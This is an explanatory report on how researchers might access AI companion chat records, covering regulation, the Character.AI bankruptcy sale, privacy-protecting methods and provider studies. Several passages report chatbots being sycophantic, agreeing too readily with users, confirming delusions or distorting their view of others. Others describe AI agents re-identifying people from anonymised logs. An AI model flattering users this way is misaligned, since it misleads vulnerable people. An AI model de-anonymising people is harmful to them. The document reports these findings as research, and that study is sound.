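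But the duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines, which must average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide in October 2026, so it would fall far short even if all of them were European. To count as a platform under the Act, a service must also store information for its users and spread it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to anyone. Character.AI's library of published characters might fit the definition, but the chats would still fit it poorly.

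ChatGPT comes closer because it can search the web. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. A designation would help researchers less if it covered only search, because a provider could then argue that a conversation about a user's marriage falls outside it, even in the same app and under the same account. Researchers may do better with chatbots inside services the Commission has already designated, such as Instagram and Snapchat, where they could argue that the chatbot contributes to the platform's risks. In March 2024 the Commission questioned several of these platforms about the risks of their generative AI.

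None of this would help researchers get Gareth's conversation records, because he is British. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up a researcher access scheme through regulations, but the Act itself does not give researchers access to any company's records.

#### The FTC's orders

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Replika's maker was not on the list. The FTC used its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

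The answers could be very informative, because the FTC can demand figures that an academic can only request, such as how many users message a companion for six hours a day, if the company has measured it. But the FTC sought mainly explanations, documents and statistics, so its staff would learn what a company had chosen to measure and could not easily measure something else. The law also stops the FTC from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. After sending similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, the FTC took until September 2024 to publish its report. On that schedule, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029.

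State attorneys general can also demand records when they suspect that a company has broken consumer law. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 and found potential privacy and consumer protection violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's chief executive told a court that 46 states and territories were investigating by October 2026. Most of what the public learns from such investigations comes from the states' complaints, which contain material chosen to win a case.

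#### Reports to the states

Over 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, by JCOTS's count. Most of the new laws aim to reduce emotional and relational risks. California's earlier law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Providers must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

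From July 2027, providers must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report covers the provider's procedures and how many times its chatbot referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will post the data on its website. Providers may not include personal information about users, so the reports will contain no conversations.

A count of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose a provider with 10 million users reports 50,000 referrals. If each one went to a different person, 0.5 percent of users received one. If 2,000 people each received 25, only 0.02 percent did. If the total doubles the next year, more users may be in crisis, or the company may have improved its detection software so that it catches people it used to miss, so a safer company could well report a higher number. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would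 need at least the number of people referred and a sample of conversations in which the software had found nothing wrong, neither of which SB 243 requires.

#### Disclosure in court

Courts have gone furthest toward opening conversation records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models. The Times and other publishers wanted to examine real conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. That duty ended in September.

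In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 percent of them were irrelevant to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Wang held that users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could see the conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

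The episode is encouraging for researchers because it shows that a provider can draw a large sample of its logs, remove identifying details and share it under controls. No academic study of companionship has had a sample close to that size. Cheng and colleagues, who checked people's accounts of their use against the logs, had the histories of 52 people. But the lawyers and experts who receive the 20 million conversations may use them only for the copyright case. They are searching for newspaper articles, and if they find that thousands of people talk to ChatGPT every night because they are lonely, they can't publish that finding.

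In lawsuits over harm, the conversations are the main evidence. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, quoted his exchanges with ChatGPT in their case against OpenAI. The public can learn a great deal about one user from such a case, but very little about other users. A case may also end before the company has to reveal much. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and the parties settled in October 2026. Jones notes that nobody outside the company knows whether Sewell's chats are still in its data, or whether it trained its models on them.

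### The sale of Character.AI

That same month, the company's whole archive came up for sale. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision and sell assets to pay them. The chief executive, Colin Adams, attributed the filing to high legal costs, trouble becoming profitable, and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its users typically spent about two hours a day on the platform, so its archive is probably one of the most detailed records of AI companionship.

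US bankruptcy law limits the sale of personal information if the company's privacy policy, as worded on the day it files for bankruptcy, forbids transferring that information to outsiders. The company may then sell it only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how the sale would affect people's privacy.

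Character.AI had updated its policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The new version allowed the transfer of personal information if the company was sold. Smalley reports that the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. It also wanted the company to show what earlier versions had told users and whether it had properly notified them of the changes. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that he later ordered the appointment after a coalition of states pressed for it. On 18 November the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert.

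By then there were two opening bidders. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, without the app or the chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for nearly everything else. The states objected that Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI picked it. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was later revealed to be behind it.

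*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that Character.AI and its buyer signed on 16 November. The contract depended on a court order that would let the chats and account data move to the buyer without anyone's further consent. The order would also free the buyer from liability for anything that had happened between users and chatbots before the sale. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that.

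Within days, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed an objection to the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. Some of the chats were sexually explicit. In others, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The attorneys general cited the company's privacy policy, which said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They complained that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. They asked the judge to reject the terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

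Lawyers disagree about how much protection users would lose. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told Bloomberg Law that bankruptcy is a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, also a privacy group, told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old policy but could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for some incentive. Saubestre spoke before the contract existed. How much protection users keep now depends mostly on what Judge Shannon writes into the order approving the sale.

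The auction began on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.50 for each US account, and the price also includes the brand, the apps and the AI models.

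Character.AI denied that it was selling people's conversations to a "data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that user information would move with it so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. This argument is serious because someone who has talked to the same character for two years might be devastated to lose it, and the relationship can't continue without the history. But a buyer can run the app honestly and also use the chats in other ways, and the states complained that nothing in the deal would prevent this.

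The company also said it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or the associated data, to the buyer. On paper, that meets one of the states' main demands. But a child who signed up with a false date of birth may still count as an adult. Read literally, the promise also does not cover anyone who chatted at 16 and has since turned 18. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025. Many of the teenagers who used it most heavily before then are therefore adults now.

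The company also did not explain what would happen to the records left behind. Deleting them would protect the children concerned, but it would also destroy much of the best evidence about the users at the centre of the lawsuits, unless investigators or courts required the company to keep it. Jones argues that deleting conversations would not prove they were gone from the models trained on them, since a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. The FTC has dealt with similar problems by ordering companies to destroy the models as well, as it did in 2022 with the maker of a weight-loss app for children.

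A university that wanted to study loneliness in the same archive would face more obstacles than the bidders did. It would need the company's agreement and the approval of an ethics board, which would probably ask about users' consent. No law would oblige the company even to reply. Smirks and Pangs needs a winning bid and a judge's signature. The requirements differ because a buyer has to hold the records to run the service and a researcher doesn't. As a result, millions of people's highly private conversations can pass to a firm that is a few weeks old, while no independent party has a right to check how those conversations affected users.

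The judge could still change the terms. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The attorneys general have asked for limits on what the buyer may do with the chats, but not for researchers to be allowed to see them.

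## Could the conversations be shared without exposing the people in them?

Even if a court or a new law gave researchers access to the records, someone would still have to protect the people in them. Removing their names may not be enough. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users so that academics could study how people search. It replaced each user's name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold. AOL withdrew the file, but other people had already copied it.

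### Why deleting names is not enough

A chat log gives a reader more clues to someone's identity than a list of searches does, because people explain their circumstances to a chatbot in full sentences. In his log, Gareth mentions his age, his job, his separation and his football. His teammates would recognise him from these details, and a stranger might be able to identify him too. Suppose 20,000 people in Britain dispatch lorries. If one in 40 of them is 41, that leaves 500. If one in 50 of those separated from a wife in the past year, that leaves ten. If one in 20 of those plays five-a-side on Thursdays, we would expect fewer than one person to fit, so anyone who does is probably Gareth. The real proportions would differ, and the clues may overlap, but a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone.

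AI agents can now identify people from anonymised text. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies agents that do this using web search. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes how an agent correctly identified one person in 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions. The agent used hints about location and employer to find a broad pool of candidates, then narrowed it using the person's role and research topic. Clues about publications left a few plausible people, and the agent chose between them by comparing events in the chats with public career histories. The researchers could confirm the match because the logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users.

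That is a single success, so it doesn't show how often such searches work. Academics also leave more traces online than lorry dispatchers do. But other people have public careers too, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports the re-identification of participants in interviews with professionals that Anthropic published in December 2025. Sometimes a single clue is enough. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) notes that non-English conversations were so rare in one of its sources that the language alone would identify the user.

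### What a model can infer about the user

A reader can also learn a lot about someone without finding out their name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tests how much can still be inferred about users after removing what they openly say about themselves. The researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age bracket, gender and country. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, found personal information in 34.5 percent of the 1.24 million messages. Much of it concerned work, habits or mood, and few messages stated an age or gender.

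The researchers had the same model remove every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They also dropped donors with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057. Then they asked the model to guess each donor's traits from the remaining messages.

| Trait | Weighted F1 score | Share of donors guessed correctly | Share correct if the model always gave the most common answer |
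|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 66% |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.51 | 52% | 40% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model wrongly puts people in a group or misses people who belong there. The percentages follow from the study's results for each group. The gender result looks less impressive as a percentage than as an F1 score, since always answering "male" would have been right for two thirds of donors.

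The model's errors followed stereotypes. It tended to guess that people who asked technical questions were men, and it correctly identified only half of the women. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It misjudged the age of all 59 donors aged 45 or over. A wrong guess can do harm too, such as when an advertiser or employer acts on it.

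The model did best at predicting users' countries, but country may also have been the easiest thing to guess. In a group like this one, someone writing in Portuguese is very likely from Brazil. The paper's introduction also describes removing place names, while its methods section describes using name detection only to measure what users had disclosed. If place names stayed in, a question about buses in Lagos would have revealed the user's country.

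Sharing only short extracts would not solve the problem. When Llama-3.3-70B settled on the correct country or gender for a donor, it typically needed only the first 5 percent of the donor's history. That model dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

### Why companion chats are harder to share

In Zaman and Garimella's data, about 7,300 of the messages with personal information were about sex and dating (1.7 percent), and about 6,100 were about mental health (1.4 percent). These came from people who mostly used ChatGPT as a general assistant, and a companion service's records would contain far more. European privacy law gives extra protection to information about health and sex life, and someone could lose a job or a marriage if it leaked.

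Before studying people, researchers normally need approval from an ethics board, which weighs the risks to participants against the value of the research. In the United States, the federal rules apply when researchers interact with people or use private information they could readily trace to a person. Logs with the names removed may therefore fall outside the rules. Excluding them made more sense when identifying someone took a team of reporters. A cautious board should now treat companion logs as identifiable even without names.

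If the rules do apply, researchers need each user's consent or a waiver from the board. The board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Asking millions of past users for consent is plainly impracticable, but the risk is hard to call minimal when the text includes sexual fantasies and suicide plans.

Gareth can consent to share his own messages, but he can't consent for his brother or his wife, whose private lives also appear in them. Virginia Commonwealth University's review board faced this problem in 1999, when a man complained that a questionnaire sent to his adult daughter for a twin study asked about his medical history. US regulators faulted the board for failing to consider whether relatives like him were research subjects too. Boards can ask researchers to remove details about other people,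 but the possible harm in Gareth's case is the quarrel with his brother, so removing those details would remove the evidence. Replacing the brother's name with "brother" keeps the evidence but gives him only modest protection.

For minors, ethics boards normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Asking for that permission may reveal to the parent what the child was hiding. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers by Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina. More than half used chatbots, and Prinstein said they did so "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers." US rules let a board waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, as in some research on abuse, provided the researchers add another safeguard. Many researchers avoid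 the problem by studying only adults, which leaves out the users at the centre of several lawsuits. Even then, the logs may include conversations with children who lied about their age. If one of them sent the chatbot a sexual image, possessing it could be a crime, even for a researcher.

#### When a log shows that someone is in danger

A researcher may open a log and find that the user was planning suicide the night before. When a study is likely to uncover such things, boards expect the researchers to decide in advance who will read the material and how quickly, who will judge the danger, and when they will break confidentiality. The consent form should tell participants about this plan, including whether anyone will read their messages in time to help.

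Protecting someone's identity makes it harder for researchers to help that person. In the consent form for Microsoft's survey study *Designing appropriate crisis management strategies for AI*, the researchers promise to put a link to mental health resources at the bottom of every page. They also promise to label responses with a code instead of a name, and to destroy the key that connects the two within six months of the study's end. Until then, they could use the key to trace someone in danger. Once the key is destroyed, neither the researchers nor anyone who stole the data could trace a participant.

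For chat logs, an independent clinician could keep the key linking codes to names, and researchers could report the code of a worrying log without learning whose it is. This would work for a few hundred logs. But if researchers run a classifier for suicidal intent over 100,000 logs, they will have a list of people who may be at risk, many of whom the classifier has flagged wrongly. Some of the messages will be years old, and a call from a stranger could frighten someone who has recovered or reveal their history to whoever picks up the phone. Researchers need to decide what to do with the list before they create it.

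### Four ways to show researchers less

The first method is to redact the log on the user's own device. The user downloads their history, and a program on their computer replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with labels such as "brother" or "employer". The user checks the result, deletes anything else they want to keep private, and uploads the rest, so the researchers never receive the original. But if the program catches 98 percent of 500 names, ten will remain, and one may be enough to identify someone. Users who delete embarrassing passages may also remove the evidence of harm. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that even a redacted log can reveal a good deal about its author.

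Automated summaries remove more information. A language model reads each conversation where it is stored and writes a short description without identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few people, so researchers see only the remaining groups. Gareth's log might become "user seeks advice on family conflict after a separation", which protects him well but omits the replies that said more and more firmly that his brother had taken sides. If the minimum group size is 50, a harm that affected 20 people will not appear.

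Researchers who need the full text could use a secure research environment, which lets them analyse the data inside a controlled system. They submit a project plan and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Once approved, they log in to a remote computer with no internet connection, where they can run programs and perhaps read conversations but can't copy anything out. Staff check every result before releasing it, and may refuse a table in which any cell represents fewer than ten people. Cutting the internet connection also stops an AI agent from searching the web for the author of a chat. Zaman and Garimella recommend this kind of controlled access, together with contracts that forbid re-identification and regular tests of what a model can infer. The main privacy risk is that a stranger may still read the conversation, and might even know the person who wrote it.

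With the most restrictive method, researchers can ask questions but get only counts back, so nobody outside the company reads any text. A researcher might ask how many adults exchanged more than 100 messages after midnight on at least ten nights in a month. But counts can still expose someone. Suppose a researcher asks how many users in Gareth's town discussed suicide and gets 12, then asks the same question about everyone in the town except lorry dispatchers and gets 11. If Gareth is the only dispatcher in town who uses the service, the researcher now knows that he discussed suicide.

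### Differential privacy and rare harms

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. To provide it, the system adds a random number to each answer, called noise. The guarantee holds if, for every possible result:

probability of the result with Gareth's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without his data

The same must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped, and for every other user. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter guarantee of privacy. If ε is 0.5, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Gareth was among the people counted could become at most 62 percent sure after seeing the answer.

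For counts, a standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and makes larger errors less likely. The scale of the noise is the most that one user can change the answer, divided by ε. If each user adds at most one to the count and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8, and 95 percent of answers fall within 6 of the true count.

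A count of 500 would therefore usually come out between 494 and 506, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose, but a count of 3 would usually come out between −3 and 9. It would be zero or lower about 11 percent of the time, so a researcher could easily conclude that a real harm had never happened.

The problem gets worse with more questions, because each answer reveals a little more about the people in the data. If 20 questions share a total ε of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.025, and the noise in each answer becomes 20 times larger.

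| True count | 95% range for a single question | 95% range when 20 questions share the same ε |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 494 to 506 | 380 to 620 |
| 50 | 44 to 56 | −70 to 170 |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | −117 to 123 |

Counting messages instead of people also requires more noise. If one user can contribute up to 100 messages to a total, the noise must be 100 times larger to hide that user than if each person were counted once.

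Large providers have an advantage because the noise doesn't grow with the number of users. A harm that affects three people in 10,000 would affect 3,000 in a service with 10 million users, and noise of about 3 would hardly change that count. The noise would hide the harm again if a researcher asked only about 17-year-olds in one state during the week after a software update, or used a small collection of donated chats.

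Even a count with little noise can be badly wrong if nobody can check the classifier behind it. Suppose 100 of a million users have developed delusions, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. The count will be about 1,100, eleven times the true number. A researcher would soon notice the mistake by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but couldn't detect it from the count alone.

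### Who would run such a system?

In August 2026, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, proposed new infrastructure for sharing conversation data. The center has taken a side in the wider dispute by advising the legal team of the family suing OpenAI over Adam Raine's death. Its proposal draws on three systems for sharing medical data.

UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers from anywhere in the world study their data. Volunteers for a similar collection of chats could agree to share their logs, answer regular questionnaires and let researchers see their health records, which would link the chats to outcomes. The main objection, which the Center raises itself, is selection bias. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people, and the roughly 5.5 percent who joined were healthier than the general population.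 People who volunteer years of companion chats may be at least as unrepresentative.

The second model is the Sentinel System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in questions and get back only the answers. The Center would like AI companies to build a similar shared system so that researchers could compare services. But AI companies have no equivalent of the 2007 law that told the FDA to create such a system, or of the standard codes that medical records use for diagnoses and drugs. To count cases of a chatbot encouraging a delusion, for example, the companies would first have to agree on a definition and use the same classifier.

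The third model, the European Genome-phenome Archive, holds genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and shares them only with researchers who meet the consent terms. An archive of chats could let researchers study the full text in the same way, ideally inside a secure environment. A committee would have to judge each application, which would give its members a lot of power over what the public learns.

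#### Dependence on the companies

In the Stanford report, Linthicum and colleagues call for partnerships in which companies supply real-world data and academics supply independence and rigour. Such partnerships would be the quickest way to get large samples, because the companies already have the data and the staff to prepare them. Two organisers of the workshop behind the report work for Anthropic, so at least one provider has shown some interest.

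Academics are less independent, however, when a company can choose its partners and end the arrangement. The Center for Humane Technology says current partnerships are one-off and require inside contacts, and that researchers who want to keep their access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Researchers must also trust the company to provide complete data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given academics for misinformation research left out about half of its US users. Facebook called this an accident, and an outside researcher noticed only because the figures did not match another Facebook report.

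Payment or legal protection might make companies more willing to share. Harvard Medicine reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist who testified to Congress about chatbots, argued that companies need incentives to share information securely with regulators and researchers. A legal duty to share would be more dependable, because a company could not stop when the findings embarrassed it. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, called for legislation to close the information gap.

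#### Legal demands and cost

A court, the police or a spouse's lawyer could demand any new copy of a conversation. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting on a British request, sought interviews that former paramilitaries had given Boston College in confidence for a history of the Northern Ireland conflict. The courts ordered the college to hand over some of the interviews. A university that collected companion chats could face similar demands in a divorce or custody case.

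US health researchers can get some protection from a certificate of confidentiality, which bars them from disclosing identifiable data in most legal proceedings without the participant's consent. The certificate would protect the university's copy of the conversations but not the provider's. A system like Sentinel avoids part of the risk because it creates no new central collection of conversations.

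Cost is another obstacle. If two trained reviewers each spend ten minutes checking a log, 10,000 logs take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's full-time work. Software, security staff and output checks cost extra. *Grounding AI Policy*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, focuses on popular AI applications partly because their makers are more likely to have the money to build the necessary systems. Smaller companion services may not have that money. If only the largest companies have to pay for researchers' access, researchers may learn least about the apps used mainly for romance or friendship.

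#### Who chooses the questions

Advocacy groups and academics have begun to organise their own programme. According to Fairplay (2026), Zak Stein founded the AI Psychological Research Coalition with support from UNC and Prinstein, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Fairplay itself, a children's advocacy group. The coalition held its first conference at UNC on 19 and 20 October 2026. The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes a gathering of psychologists and civil society leaders, and Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026) also mentions lawyers and parents.

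SmarterArticles reports that participants agreed on seven research areas, including mental illness, dependency and child development, and on a plan for shared research infrastructure. In written answers to the US Senate a year earlier, Prinstein (2025) had asked for structured, privacy-preserving access to anonymised user interaction data. Those data are hard to anonymise without losing the details that psychologists need.

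The coalition calls its literature review "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can help researchers find money and reach families whom universities might miss. But if campaigners also decided who could use the data, a proposal to test whether companions reduce loneliness might get lower priority than studies of harm. A committee run by companies might have the opposite bias. One safeguard would be a committee that includes users and independent scientists, publishes every application with the reasons for each decision, and lets rejected researchers appeal.

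Users could also decide which studies may use their chats. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) reports an experiment in which 91.7 percent of 205 Swiss residents agreed to donate anonymised questions they had asked a chatbot about upcoming referendums. Giving people detailed controls did not make them more likely to donate, but those who had the controls used them to restrict what others could do with their data. People would probably be more cautious with a year of messages to a companion. If many of them allowed research on loneliness but refused research on sex or suicide, studies of the most serious harms would have the least data.

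## What do the companies' own analyses show, and can outsiders check them?

A chatbot provider already holds its users' conversations, so it can study them without building an archive or recruiting participants. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this several times since 2025, using language models to read the conversations so that employees don't have to. Their studies cover far more people than any academic survey and supply almost all the public figures on how often users across an entire chatbot service show signs of suicidal planning or delusion.

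### How a provider studies a million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the method in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and outside academics. They examined how often Claude might leave people with false beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the user ended up worse off.

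The analysis began with a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as most coding sessions, and kept 110,233, or about 7 percent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered kinds of disempowerment, and four covered circumstances that might make it more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot.

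The larger model also described what happened in these conversations, and software turned the descriptions into group summaries. The researchers saw the summaries and totals but did not read the sampled conversations. To test the classifiers, they read only chats that users had submitted as feedback.

### How common are emotional and troubling conversations?

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a similar method on about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Anthropic first removed requests to produce content, such as stories and advertisements. In 2.9 percent of the original sample, people sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent.

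Users' language tended to become slightly more positive during the supportive conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this may partly be because people often describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later. The study left out delusions and extreme use, and it could not examine dependence because it did not follow individual users.

The 2.9 percent is a share of conversations, not of people. If every user had 34 conversations, one of them about a personal problem, the share would be 2.9 percent even though every user had sought support. So the figure is compatible with Pew's finding that 10 percent of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

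In 2026 Anthropic sampled another million conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Around 6 percent asked for personal guidance, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* The new category also included questions about careers, health and money, so the figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled in a year.

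Anthropic also measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or give in to them. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. A newer model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance.

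OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers more serious problems and estimates the share of users who showed possible signs of each in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out, so these small percentages represent a great many people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
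|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person may show several of these signs. The message figure for suicide is also broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had stayed at 0.15 percent, about 1.35 million users would have shown signs of suicidal planning each week.

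A weekly rate isn't enough to work out how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure would also be 0.15 percent if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 52 times higher, or 7.8 percent, if they were different people each week. The actual figure is presumably somewhere between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by following accounts over time.

In Anthropic's December 2025 sample, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting reality, such as confirming a delusion or making up information, in 0.076 percent of conversations. That is about one in 1,300, or roughly 1,140 conversations in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

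About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily, most often about what another person thought or felt. Gareth's questions about his brother fit this description well. But the study rated each conversation separately, so if he had asked them in a new chat each night, the ratings would not have shown Claude's replies growing more certain.

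### What happened to heavy users

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which reports research combining conversation logs, a survey and a randomised trial.

In its log analysis, OpenAI ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for 25 emotional themes and cues, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT calling the user "honey". It focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice feature, and compared a random group of them with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

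About 6,000 of the power users held most of their conversations in English. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these few. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, but a minority's rose, and OpenAI could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in their lives caused this.

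The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, and 4,076 people responded. OpenAI had enough English conversations from around 400 of them to compare with their answers. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered more of the emotional classifiers, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But people chose whether to answer, and the pop-up would have missed anyone who used only the mobile app, where the voice feature first appeared.

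The trial was a separate study of paid volunteers. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Participants were supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

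At the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people in the text group. The coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 and −0.03, on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 4. People given a voice chatbot also talked for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of any effect of the voice and means the comparison is not purely experimental.

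People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the researchers did not assign people to long or short use. Participants who were less sociable at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation was weak (−0.09). Fang and colleagues controlled for starting scores, but something else that month could have both isolated people and given them more time to chat.

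Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out seasonal changes as the cause. The trial also provides little evidence about heavy companion use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28, whereas Gareth spent 85 minutes a day and Character.AI's users typically spend about two hours.

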